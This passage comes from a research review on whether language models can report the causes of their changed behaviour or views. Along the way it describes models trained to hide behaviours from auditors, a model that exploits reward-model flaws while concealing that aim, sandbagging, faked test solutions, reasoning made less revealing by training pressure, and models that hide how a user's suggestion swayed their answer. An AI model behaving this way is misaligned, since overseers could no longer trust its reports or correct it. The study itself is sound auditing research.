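L(*A*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *q*; θ₀ + τᵢ + *A*)

Here *q* is the question, *yᵢ* is the correct topic for version *i*, *n* is the number of versions and *p* is the probability of the correct answer. The question, the original weights and the adapter are the same every time, so only τᵢ can make one version answer "basketball" and another "Harry Potter". If the adapter gives the right answer for a version it was not trained on, that answer must depend on what fine-tuning changed, unlike the answer "I was trained with human feedback".

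Goel and colleagues hid each topic behind a trigger to make it hard to discover. One model brought up basketball only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on another 100, leaving the trigger out of the question. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the true topic. For versions of Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When the researchers instead asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic from its replies, the score was only 1.38.

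In a second test, they fine-tuned each model on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but did not include the headline itself. They trained a second adapter to recover the headline. The table shows how each adapter did on both tasks for Qwen3-4B.

| Adapter | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to report topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
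| Trained to report headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on its own task and was almost useless on the other. A developer who already knew that training had given a model a favourite topic could use the first adapter to identify it, but someone who didn't know what kind of change to look for would get little help from either.

The researchers also trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test models for each of five original models. Betley and colleagues' models could not name their triggers either. Training a model to report on itself therefore does not necessarily help it report every part of what it learned. A developer might learn that a model has a hidden interest in basketball without learning what triggers it.

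A good score on hidden topics also doesn't show whether the adapter is reporting a model's training or its new behaviour, because both had the same topic. An adapter that detected only a tendency to talk about basketball would still answer the question about training correctly. Testing the adapter on the cat-loving student could separate these possibilities, because "cats" would describe the student's behaviour and "numbers" would describe its training data.

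### From topics to behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this method to many more kinds of behaviour. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B on a total of 682 behaviours in up to eight categories. One version always chose the cheapest home, another played down fire risks, and a third introduced errors only when someone asked it to correct spelling. They trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour, as Goel and colleagues had done. The correct answer for the third version would be something like "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

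These answers describe only what a model does now, so the method tests less of a model's account than Goel and colleagues' question about training does, although it covers many more behaviours.

An adapter trained this way can learn to invent behaviours, since during training there is always one to report. The researchers tried to reduce this in a second stage. They held out a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage and had the adapter describe models with those behaviours. A judge scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring one. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage raised the rate of correct reports, especially on models unlike those in the adapter's training.

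The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with concerning behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests. Their developers had also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of one or more tools and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. It did so 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internals.

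A lead of 6 points is useful but fairly small. The score measures how well the investigator did, and the investigator had ten attempts and could combine the adapter's reports with other evidence. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. But if a model gives one correct description among many wrong ones, someone who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which to believe.

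The adapters worked much better on larger models. Shenoy and colleagues tested this using simpler training that left out the second stage. They measured how often a model with an adapter correctly described behaviours that were absent from the adapter's training data but belonged to categories in it. The rate rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

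Training on more categories of behaviour also helped, mostly with familiar categories. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate of correct descriptions on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

### Sixteen behaviours and no aim

One of the hardest cases was a model whose training produced 52 behaviours that all served one purpose. Its developers had taught it to exploit the flaws of reward models, which score another model's answers during training, often in place of human raters, and to conceal this aim. Shenoy and colleagues added their adapter and asked the model 100 general questions about its behaviour. It reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 had not been directly taught in training.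 The model never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

One possible reason is that the model's training in concealment protected the aim better than the individual behaviours. The adapter had also learned to report one behaviour per model, and only a few of the descriptions it learned from included an aim, as in "I downplay fire risks to cause harm." Or the model may have had no single disposition that corresponded to the aim, only many habits that served it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

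For someone trying to understand why the model changed, its failure to admit the aim is more serious than its failure to admit 36 of the behaviours. The aim explains why behaviours with little else in common appeared together, and knowing it would help predict new ones. A developer who heard only the 16 admissions might correct each of those behaviours and leave the rest of the pattern in place. Even if the model had confessed the aim, it would not have fully explained the change, because it would still have left out the documents and demonstrations that instilled the aim.

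Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can report behaviours that were present before its own training began. They used two behaviours from AuditBench: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. When Shenoy and colleagues introduced these behaviours after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of its answers, respectively. When they trained the adapter on versions of a model that already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour.

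The drop may come from the adapter's training. Every version it was trained on already had the old behaviour, but the correct answer always described a newer one, so training would have discouraged the adapter from mentioning the old one. This would be a problem for a developer who wants to know about long-standing dispositions. It would help someone looking for a recent change, but a report still wouldn't prove that the behaviour was new, since the adapter sometimes reported old ones.

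The adapter also produces false reports. When the researchers added it to the original Llama, with no behaviour implanted, it often reported behaviours from its training set that the model didn't have. A similar problem appeared with two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag (perform badly on purpose). The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models and 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that did not sandbag. If each answer is treated as a yes-or-no judgement, the balanced accuracy is about 0.59, the average of 0.330 and 0.842.

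The details of these admissions were also mostly wrong. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user supplied a password. Sandbagging had taken this form in the adapter's training examples, but the two models did not behave this way. The adapter may have detected roughly what kind of behaviour was present and filled in the rest from its training examples, much as people explain a choice with reasons that usually apply to such choices.

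### Picking the cause from a list

A model that cannot describe its training unaided might still recognise it. Betley and colleagues trained models to make a player say a particular word, and the models could then pick that word from a list of 100. Shenoy and colleagues trained a version of their adapter partly on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a described behaviour. It answered more than 90% of these correctly for models it had not been trained on. But the word and the behaviours were things the models had learned to produce, so these results do not show that models can recognise the examples that taught them.

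Researchers do not seem to have tested whether a model can pick its actual training set from several plausible ones. They could train one model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favours cats, and another on conversations that praise cats, until both favoured cats equally. They could then ask each model, in a fresh conversation, whether it had been trained on numbers from a teacher that favours cats, numbers from an ordinary teacher, conversations about cats or conversations about cooking.

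A model that reasoned from its present preference would choose the conversations about cats in either case, so it would be right for only one of the two models. Credit should therefore depend on whether the two models give different answers. Choosing between the two sets of numbers would be hardest, because it requires some trace of the connection between the numbers and the preference. The test would also need to vary the order and wording of the options, since a model might favour one option for reasons unrelated to its training.

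### Explanations that follow later changes

A model's explanations of its answers can follow later changes in its behaviour, as GPT-4o's self-predictions partly did in Binder and colleagues' experiment. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint from the user, and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained the model to predict these results. Training it to explain itself also tends to change how it answers, so they added a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour:

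total loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift in behaviour

λ sets the weight of the penalty on drift, but some answers changed even with the penalty. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The training example would then teach the model to say that removing the hint changes its answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, that explanation is out of date, because removing the hint would make no difference.

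In cases like this, where the old explanation and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The researchers call this introspective coupling. They also found it when the model judged whether the author of a story had behaved badly (82%) and when it decided whether to refuse requests from users in different roles (63%). Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. The Llama model in *Strangers to Themselves* also partly described its old behaviour after learning from a record of it.

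Guo and colleagues tested whether the answers and explanations depended on the same processing by copying activations from one question to another and measuring how the answer and explanation changed. Changes that altered the answer tended to alter the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

The cause of the coupling is less clear. The researchers propose that it appears only if the training explanations stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. When they deliberately made some of the explanations wrong, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right and disappeared at 60%. But it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Random errors may disrupt the coupling more than another model's consistent answers do.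 The explanations were still less accurate with Llama's examples (69% correct) than with Qwen's own (88%). The researchers also report evidence against their hypothesis from varying the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights.

In the test most relevant to changed views, the researchers added other training at the same time. In one case, they included warm, empathetic dialogues, which make models more inclined to agree with users. The model's behaviour shifted, and so did its explanations, although nobody had updated the examples the explanations were based on. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers could use such explanations to notice unintended effects of training.

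As in the earlier experiments, though, developers would have to compare the model's current and past behaviour themselves. The more closely the model's explanations match its current behaviour, the less they reveal about how it behaved before. The model also does not name the empathetic dialogues as a possible cause of the change.

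## Can a model say what in a conversation changed its view?

When a conversation changes a model's view, the cause is usually still in the model's context. The model can reread every argument before it answers, whereas after fine-tuning it has to rely on a trace in its weights. But a long conversation contains many possible causes, and the one that looks most relevant may not be the one that changed the view.

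### How far talking and reading shift a model

The 54.7% shift that Geng and colleagues report for GPT-5 after ten rounds of debate comes from a comparison of four activities: debate, persuasion, reading and web research. In the first two, two models debated each other or one tried to persuade the other. These activities used moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists perform without all the permits they need, and requests that some models accept and others refuse. For reading and web research, the researchers asked a model 51 political questions, such as whether to support stricter gun control, before and after it read a long text or researched the topic on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, and its persuasion column covers persuasion by facts and evidence.

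| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after only reading and summarising political texts, with nobody trying to persuade it. Across the models, answers tended to move towards the politics of the texts they had read. Doing research had less effect, which the researchers attributed to agents collecting short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

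The debate figures probably overstate how easily models change their views in general, because the researchers chose questions on which the models disagreed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that models in two-member debates switched answers in only 4.1 to 5.2% of comparisons with their own previous turn. This rate is much lower partly because it counts switches from one turn to the next, whereas Geng and colleagues compared answers before and after ten rounds. A model with an independent 5% chance of switching at each of ten turns would have a 40% chance of switching at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

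The same debates show that a model's words are an imperfect sign of whether it has changed its answer. When a model expressed strong agreement with another model's objection to its answer, it switched every time if the two were copies of one model or belonged to the same family. If they came from different families, it switched in 55% of cases and kept its answer in the rest.

It is also hard to tell which kind of argument changed a model's view. Geng and colleagues had the persuading model use one technique at a time. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers in response to facts, 65.7% in response to appeals to empathy, and 64.4% when the persuader cited respected or high-status people. Appeals to social norms changed 62.9%, and appeals to values changed 60.8%. If GPT-5 changes its answer after hearing a list of facts and says that the evidence convinced it, that may be true, but citing admired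 people who held the same opinion worked nearly as often. The averages don't show whether each technique changed the same answers, so checking GPT-5's explanation would require rerunning that conversation without the facts.

### Hiding the sentences that look responsible

Geng and colleagues did something like this with the political texts. To find the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, they used a program that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. Then they replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a note that the content had been redacted, and gave the model the rest. In a second version, they gave the model only those closest sentences. The table shows the percentage of Grok 4's stated beliefs that shifted.

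| Closest sentences | Conservative texts, sentences hidden | Conservative texts, sentences alone | Progressive texts, sentences hidden | Progressive texts, sentences alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 73.3 |

This experiment covered ten selected topics and six texts, so its rates aren't comparable with Grok 4's overall 27.2%. The rates are also rough, because each is based on only 30 combinations of three texts and ten topics. A single answer changes a rate by 3.3 points.

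Even so, hiding the relevant sentences didn't prevent the shifts. For example, Grok 4 might read a conservative book, turn against gun control, and cite a passage on gun ownership as the reason. If that passage is among the sentences closest to the topic, hiding it along with the others would usually have left the new view in place, and Grok 4 would be citing it only because it is about guns.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from a text's broader framing, not from specific information about the topic. For Grok 4, the evidence also fits another explanation. With conservative texts, 83.3% of the beliefs still shifted when the 50 sentences closest to the topic were hidden, and 90.0% shifted when only those sentences were shown. Perhaps the relevant passages and the rest of the book were each enough to cause the shift. If so, the passage on gun ownership could have persuaded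 Grok 4, but a removal test would miss its effect because the remaining text would have caused the same shift.

The researchers acknowledge that similarity in meaning is also an imperfect guide to relevance. A chapter on distrust of central government could change a model's answer about gun control without mentioning guns. The longest texts, at 80,000 words, have roughly 4,000 sentences, so even the largest redaction could leave plenty of related material. DeepSeek-V3.1's results are inconclusive. As the researchers hid more sentences, its shifts became less common with conservative texts, falling from 16.6% to 6.7%, but more common with progressive ones, rising from 10.0% to 27.8%.

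### Did the user's suggestion matter?

The effect of a single sentence from the user is much easier to test than the effect of a book. Zhou and colleagues put 1,708 questions to eleven leading models. About half were trivia questions and the rest concerned common misconceptions. Each question was asked with the suggestion "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The prompt also told the model to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers compared that line with the result of a removal test. This tests only whether a model can identify the cause of a change, and it covers single answers to factual questions rather than long-held views.

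The table shows six of the eleven models, including those with the highest and lowest balanced accuracy (guessing scores 0.50).

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it mattered | Credited it when it did not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
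| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models left the user's suggestion out of their explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to credit it in 90% of the cases where it had determined the answer. GPT-5 mini has almost the same balanced accuracy but errs in the opposite direction, crediting the suggestion nearly as often when it had made no difference as when it had determined the answer. Neither pattern helps a user tell whether the model confirmed their guess independently or only repeated it.

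The researchers also checked the full text of replies whose last line credited nothing, and found an admission that the suggestion had affected the answer in at most 3% of the influential cases. Some replies mentioned the suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without saying that the answer depended on it.

User suggestions seldom swayed the models. Wrong suggestions determined the answer to 0.6–5.9% of trivia questions, depending on the model, and 3.1–11.8% of questions about misconceptions. "None" is therefore nearly always correct, and a model that always writes it will seem reliable to anyone who checks a few ordinary replies, even though its errors are concentrated in the few cases where the user most needs the warning.

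Zhou and colleagues also put the suggested answer in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. When the prompt presented it as an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92% of the cases where it had influenced the answer and in none where it hadn't, for a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When the prompt presented it as a neutral note, the model credited it in 100% of the cases where it had mattered and 96% where it hadn't. The model credited influential suggestions from users only 8% of the time. Some of these figures rest on few cases (40 for the answer key), but the differences are very large. They look more like separate habits of mentioning some sources and not others than a general ability to tell what an answer depended on.

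### Training on the model's own counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill with a method they call CREDIT. They had a model answer questions with supplied information and finish with the line about what it relied on. They used the removal test to find out whether the information had mattered, and corrected only the last line to match the result. If the user's suggestion had determined the answer, the corrected line credited the user and added "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, it was "none". Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the corrected replies. The labels came from the model's own answers without the suggestion, so no human had to judge what had influenced it.

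This training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model credited none of the influential suggestions. Afterwards, it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited the suggestion in 14% of the other cases. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines between examples, so that the model learned the format but not the facts, the score was only 0.50. Stating the rule in the prompt without training raised it only to 0.51.

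A third comparison scored a model's reasoning separately from its final answers. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to admit the influence in its reasoning, which users in this set-up do not see. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final answers still scored 0.50. So the model could often identify the influence in its reasoning and then tell the user that it had relied on nothing. This was one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and the leading models may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues could not make the same comparison for those models because the companies' services hide the reasoning.

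The score of 0.86 is less impressive than it sounds. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, though it uses no information about how the model reached its answer. It does well because a model rarely adopts a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it. On a harder test that uses only the answers that agree with the user, the rule scores exactly 0.50, and CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77. This is still a large gain, and a better estimate than 0.86 of how well the trained model can tell influence from agreement.

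The trained model still makes some mistakes. It answered Bobby Ewing in all four reruns when asked, without a suggestion, which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that answer but reported that it had relied on nothing, and its reasoning attributed the answer to its own knowledge. The students in the busing experiment similarly failed to credit the discussion that had changed their views.

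The model made the opposite mistake when asked how many houses are in a game of Monopoly. It answered 32 every time without help, but when the user suggested 32, it credited the user and falsely claimed that it would not have given this answer otherwise. Of 50 undeserved credits the researchers examined, 48 were of this kind.

Both errors were more common when the model was unsure of the answer. It failed to credit 46% of influential information if one of its four unaided answers had agreed with it, compared with 29% if none had. Undeserved credit rose from 16% to 40% when one of the four unaided answers differed. The views a model changes during a conversation are probably often ones it held weakly, so its reports about them may contain more errors than average.

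The training also carried over unevenly to other kinds of influence. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of tool results, such as a web search. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53, apparently because it had learned to attribute influence either to the user or to nothing. The full method trained the model on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. It improved reports about a user's claimed expertise, which the training had not covered, from 0.68 to 0.79, but made almost no difference for notes in the system prompt.

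Real conversations usually contain several conflicting influences. When Zhou and colleagues gave models two conflicting pieces of information, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.75, up from 0.64 before training. But when another AI's answer was the influential piece, the trained Qwen models credited it only 8 to 9% of the time, even though their training had included that kind of information without a conflicting piece. This suggests that models would have trouble explaining their changes of view in debates like the ones Geng and colleagues ran, where the most likely cause of any change is something another AI wrote.

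### Causes that nobody planted

In these experiments the researchers knew where to look because they had put the suggestion there. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes in prompts that people had written for their own purposes. In their method, CHIVE, a model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits make the behaviour more or less common, and another model judges how well the results support the resulting explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

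Some of the causes would be hard to guess. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in a piece of code, and the mistake nearly disappeared when the investigator renamed the inputs "max" and "min". But one misleading name did not fully explain the mistake. The investigator tried other names and recorded how often Gemma still made it.

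| Names of the two inputs | Misstated the range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The middle rows show that neither "max" nor "min" alone caused many mistakes. Gemma made the mistake reliably only when both names appeared together, suggesting a lower and an upper limit. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did barely helped, and Gemma still got the range wrong 73% of the time.

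This is the reverse of the problem with Grok 4's reading, where either part of the book may have been enough, so removing one part had little effect. Here both names were necessary, so removing either one almost eliminated the error. If Gemma's explanation cited only "max", a removal test would support it, even though the explanation left out half of the cause.

The reasoning a model writes before answering does not necessarily reveal what caused the answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning visible, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Fame may have helped, but it was rarely enough when the show was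 listed last. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers overlooked the effect of position in the same way.

Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that in a small test run, the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% when training included such a penalty.

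### Predicting an effect and explaining it

Karvonen and colleagues used their investigations to train models in two ways. In the first, a model saw its own earlier reply and a proposed edit to the prompt, and answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. In the second, it explained in its own words why it had behaved as it did. They then tested both skills on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Some hints were opinions that users added to stories about personal conflicts, and others were cues to the answer to an exam question. The hint had changed the model's answer in half of the cases.

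The first number in each cell of the table is how often the trained model correctly recognised that the hint had mattered, and the second is how often it wrongly claimed this.

| Model | Question | User's opinion | Exam cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Would your answer change without it?" | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Why did you answer that?" | 84% / 82% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | "Would your answer change without it?" | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
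| Qwen3.5-397B | "Why did you answer that?" | 61% / 31% | 70% / 29% |

The smaller model learned prediction more easily than explanation. Its explanations often mentioned the hint, but almost exactly as often when the hint had made no difference as when it had, so they didn't indicate whether the hint had mattered.

The larger model's results are less clear. Averaged over both kinds of hint, its accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.64 on the yes-or-no question and from 0.59 to 0.68 on the open one, the same improvement. Even after training, it was strongly biased toward answering no, which lowered its accuracy on the yes-or-no question.

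Prediction worked better on the natural behaviours that the investigations had uncovered. Both trained models predicted the effects of new edits much more accurately than before training. The researchers judged the explanations by giving them to other models, which had to predict the effects of the same edits. The trained models' explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

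A yes-or-no question names a possible cause, while an open question requires the model to find the cause among everything in its context. Asking an assistant whether a particular argument changed its view may therefore reveal more than asking "What changed your mind?" But without training, the direct question can be useless too. Before its training, Qwen3-8B said in at least 99% of cases that the hint had mattered, whether or not it had.

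Reading Gemma's activations didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict what would change Gemma's natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change Gemma's behaviour. They scored Opus by how often it would rank a true claim about an edit above a false one, where guessing gives 0.50. Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools for interpreting activations.

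Activations had been much more revealing about narrow fine-tuning, where GPT-5 could identify a love of cats that nothing in the text explained. This may be because thoughts of cats stand out when nobody has mentioned cats. In a conversation, the cause is already in the text, and the investigator needs to find the link between it and the behaviour. One of the three tools describes activations in ordinary sentences, but its descriptions included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

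### Replaying a long deliberation

All the tests of self-reports so far cover a single reply or a short exchange with one or two possible causes. Researchers do not seem to have published the most direct test, in which they would let a model change its view over a long discussion, ask it what changed its mind, and replay the discussion without the cause it names.

The materials for part of such a study exist. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tells a model that it wrote a post on an online forum, shows it a challenger's reply, and asks whether the reply changed its view and why. But the model didn't write the post and may never have held the view it says it has given up, so there is no earlier answer of its own to compare with the new one. A replay study would need to start from views the model itself expresses, like those Geng and colleagues recorded before their debates.

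Researchers would also have to be careful about when they ask, because a request for an account can alter the state that the account is supposed to describe, as it seems to have done for the Swedish participants. In one experiment in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a long conversation about chakras shifted the patterns in a model's activations. The researchers then added one more exchange, in which the user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to report anything problematic in its replies. The model criticised what it had written, and the shift partly reversed. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the view in one copy of the conversation and asking for the explanation in another.

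Suppose a model supports a policy in 20% of answers before a discussion and 80% afterwards, and says that the first of two arguments convinced it. Let *p*(*c*) be its rate of support after the whole conversation *c*, *p*(*c* without *j*) the rate when argument *j* is missing, *p*(*j*) the rate when it has read argument *j* and nothing else, and *p*(∅) the rate when it has read nothing. The replay should then measure two things:

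loss = *p*(*c*) − *p*(*c* without *j*)

gain = *p*(*j*) − *p*(∅)

Measuring the loss is an ordinary removal test. The gain shows whether the argument could have changed the view by itself. The invented figures below show why both are needed.

| What the model has read | If either argument is enough | If the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| The whole conversation | 80% | 80% |
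| Everything except the first argument | 75% | 25% |
| Only the first argument | 70% | 25% |
| Loss | 5 points | 55 points |
| Gain | 50 points | 5 points |

The model's explanation is incomplete in both cases, although the removal test alone makes it look false in the first and true in the second. A fully accurate explanation would be "either argument would have convinced me" in the first case and "I needed both" in the second. Grok 4's reading may have been closer to the first case, and Gemma's mistake about the code was close to the second.

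Taking an argument out of a long discussion is harder than taking a hint out of a prompt, because later turns refer back to the argument. If it appears at turn four and the model repeats it at turn nine, deleting turn four leaves a copy behind. Researchers could delete every repetition, but that would also remove some of the model's own reasoning. They could instead rerun the discussion many times from turn four without the argument. This would show whether the model would have reached the same view if nobody had made the argument, though the new discussions might bring in arguments that the original didn't contain. The two methods could give different answers, and a model's claim that "the argument at turn four changed my mind" doesn't specify which method should be used to check it.

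The study would also need the usual controls: discussions that left the model's view unchanged, and a second model that guesses the decisive argument from the transcript. If the researchers removed ten arguments one at a time, left the rest of the discussion as it was, and collected 30 answers after each removal, they would need only 300 answers per view.

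## Does a model notice when it is credited with a view it did not hold?

When we ask a model why it changed its mind, we assume that it did and that we have its earlier view right. A user who misremembers a long conversation may tell a model that it used to favour a policy it had opposed. If the model accepts this and explains why its view changed, it describes a change that never happened. Researchers can test for this error by deliberately misreporting a model's earlier answer, much as the choice-blindness experiments did with people.

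### Annotators who let a swap pass

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested both people and models this way. Fifty recruits each read 20 pairs of AI replies and chose the better reply in each pair, a job that AI developers often pay people to do. For half of the pairs, they then saw a new page with a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

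Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One of them had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu had language models sort the justifications by which reply they described, then checked the results by hand.

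| What the justification described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply the page showed | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly defended a choice they had not made. Wu takes the 34.5% as a sign that some memory of the real choice survived even though the person did not report the swap. Inattention would explain that figure just as well, since someone who has just picked a reply can write down the reasons without reading the page again. Many participants may also have had no firm preference. Their choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

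Wu worried mainly about reward models, which developers train on choices like these. When Wu swapped the labels on 10% of the training pairs, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the damage. But ordinary annotation sites do not swap people's choices, so the 91% measures how often people fail to object to a false record, not how many labels are wrong.

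### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to each of 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model picked the better reply and gave its reasons. In the next message, the user calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked what made that reply stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0%. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times out of 100. In one case where it accepted the statement, it had first called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user said it had preferred A, it praised A for being direct and criticized B.

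Most of the models did far better than the annotators, but they also had an easier task. The annotators' page did not show their real choice, whereas the models could read theirs, along with their reasons, in the previous message. To find out how much this mattered, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the letter of the chosen reply. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six still caught nearly every false statement.

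DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect score seems to have come from rereading its written reasons and finding that they contradicted the user. Wu describes this as shallow text matching. If the model had been drawing on a lasting record of its own judgement, removing the paragraph of reasons should have made little difference.

Still, DeepSeek-R1 could read its earlier answer, and "B" contradicts "you preferred A" as plainly as a paragraph would. A single letter may carry too little weight against a confident user, or DeepSeek-R1, with no reasons on record, may have treated the message as a request to argue for A. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the model failed to notice the contradiction or noticed it and accepted the claim anyway. The six models that kept objecting only needed to read one letter, so their success isn't evidence of self-knowledge either.

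Compaction could leave a model with a similarly thin record of its old view, if the summary kept its conclusion and dropped its argument.

Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more readily when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the choice of the original human annotators, which measures disagreement with people rather than how firmly the model held its view. The result may only mean that models are easier to talk into defending a reply that most readers would find better.

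Wu tested social pressure separately. The user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, then said that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. A failure to notice an error can't explain this, because the models had the correct record in front of them and the user had just confirmed it. The same models almost always corrected a false statement about their preference.

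A model that accepts a false record of its old view will get that view wrong when it explains how its view changed. A model that gives way to pressure has changed its answer, but it may not name the pressure as the cause. Wu did not ask the models what caused the change. Most of Zhou and colleagues' models seldom credited a user's suggestion, so many of Wu's models would probably have cited the merits of the other reply.

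### Answers the model never gave

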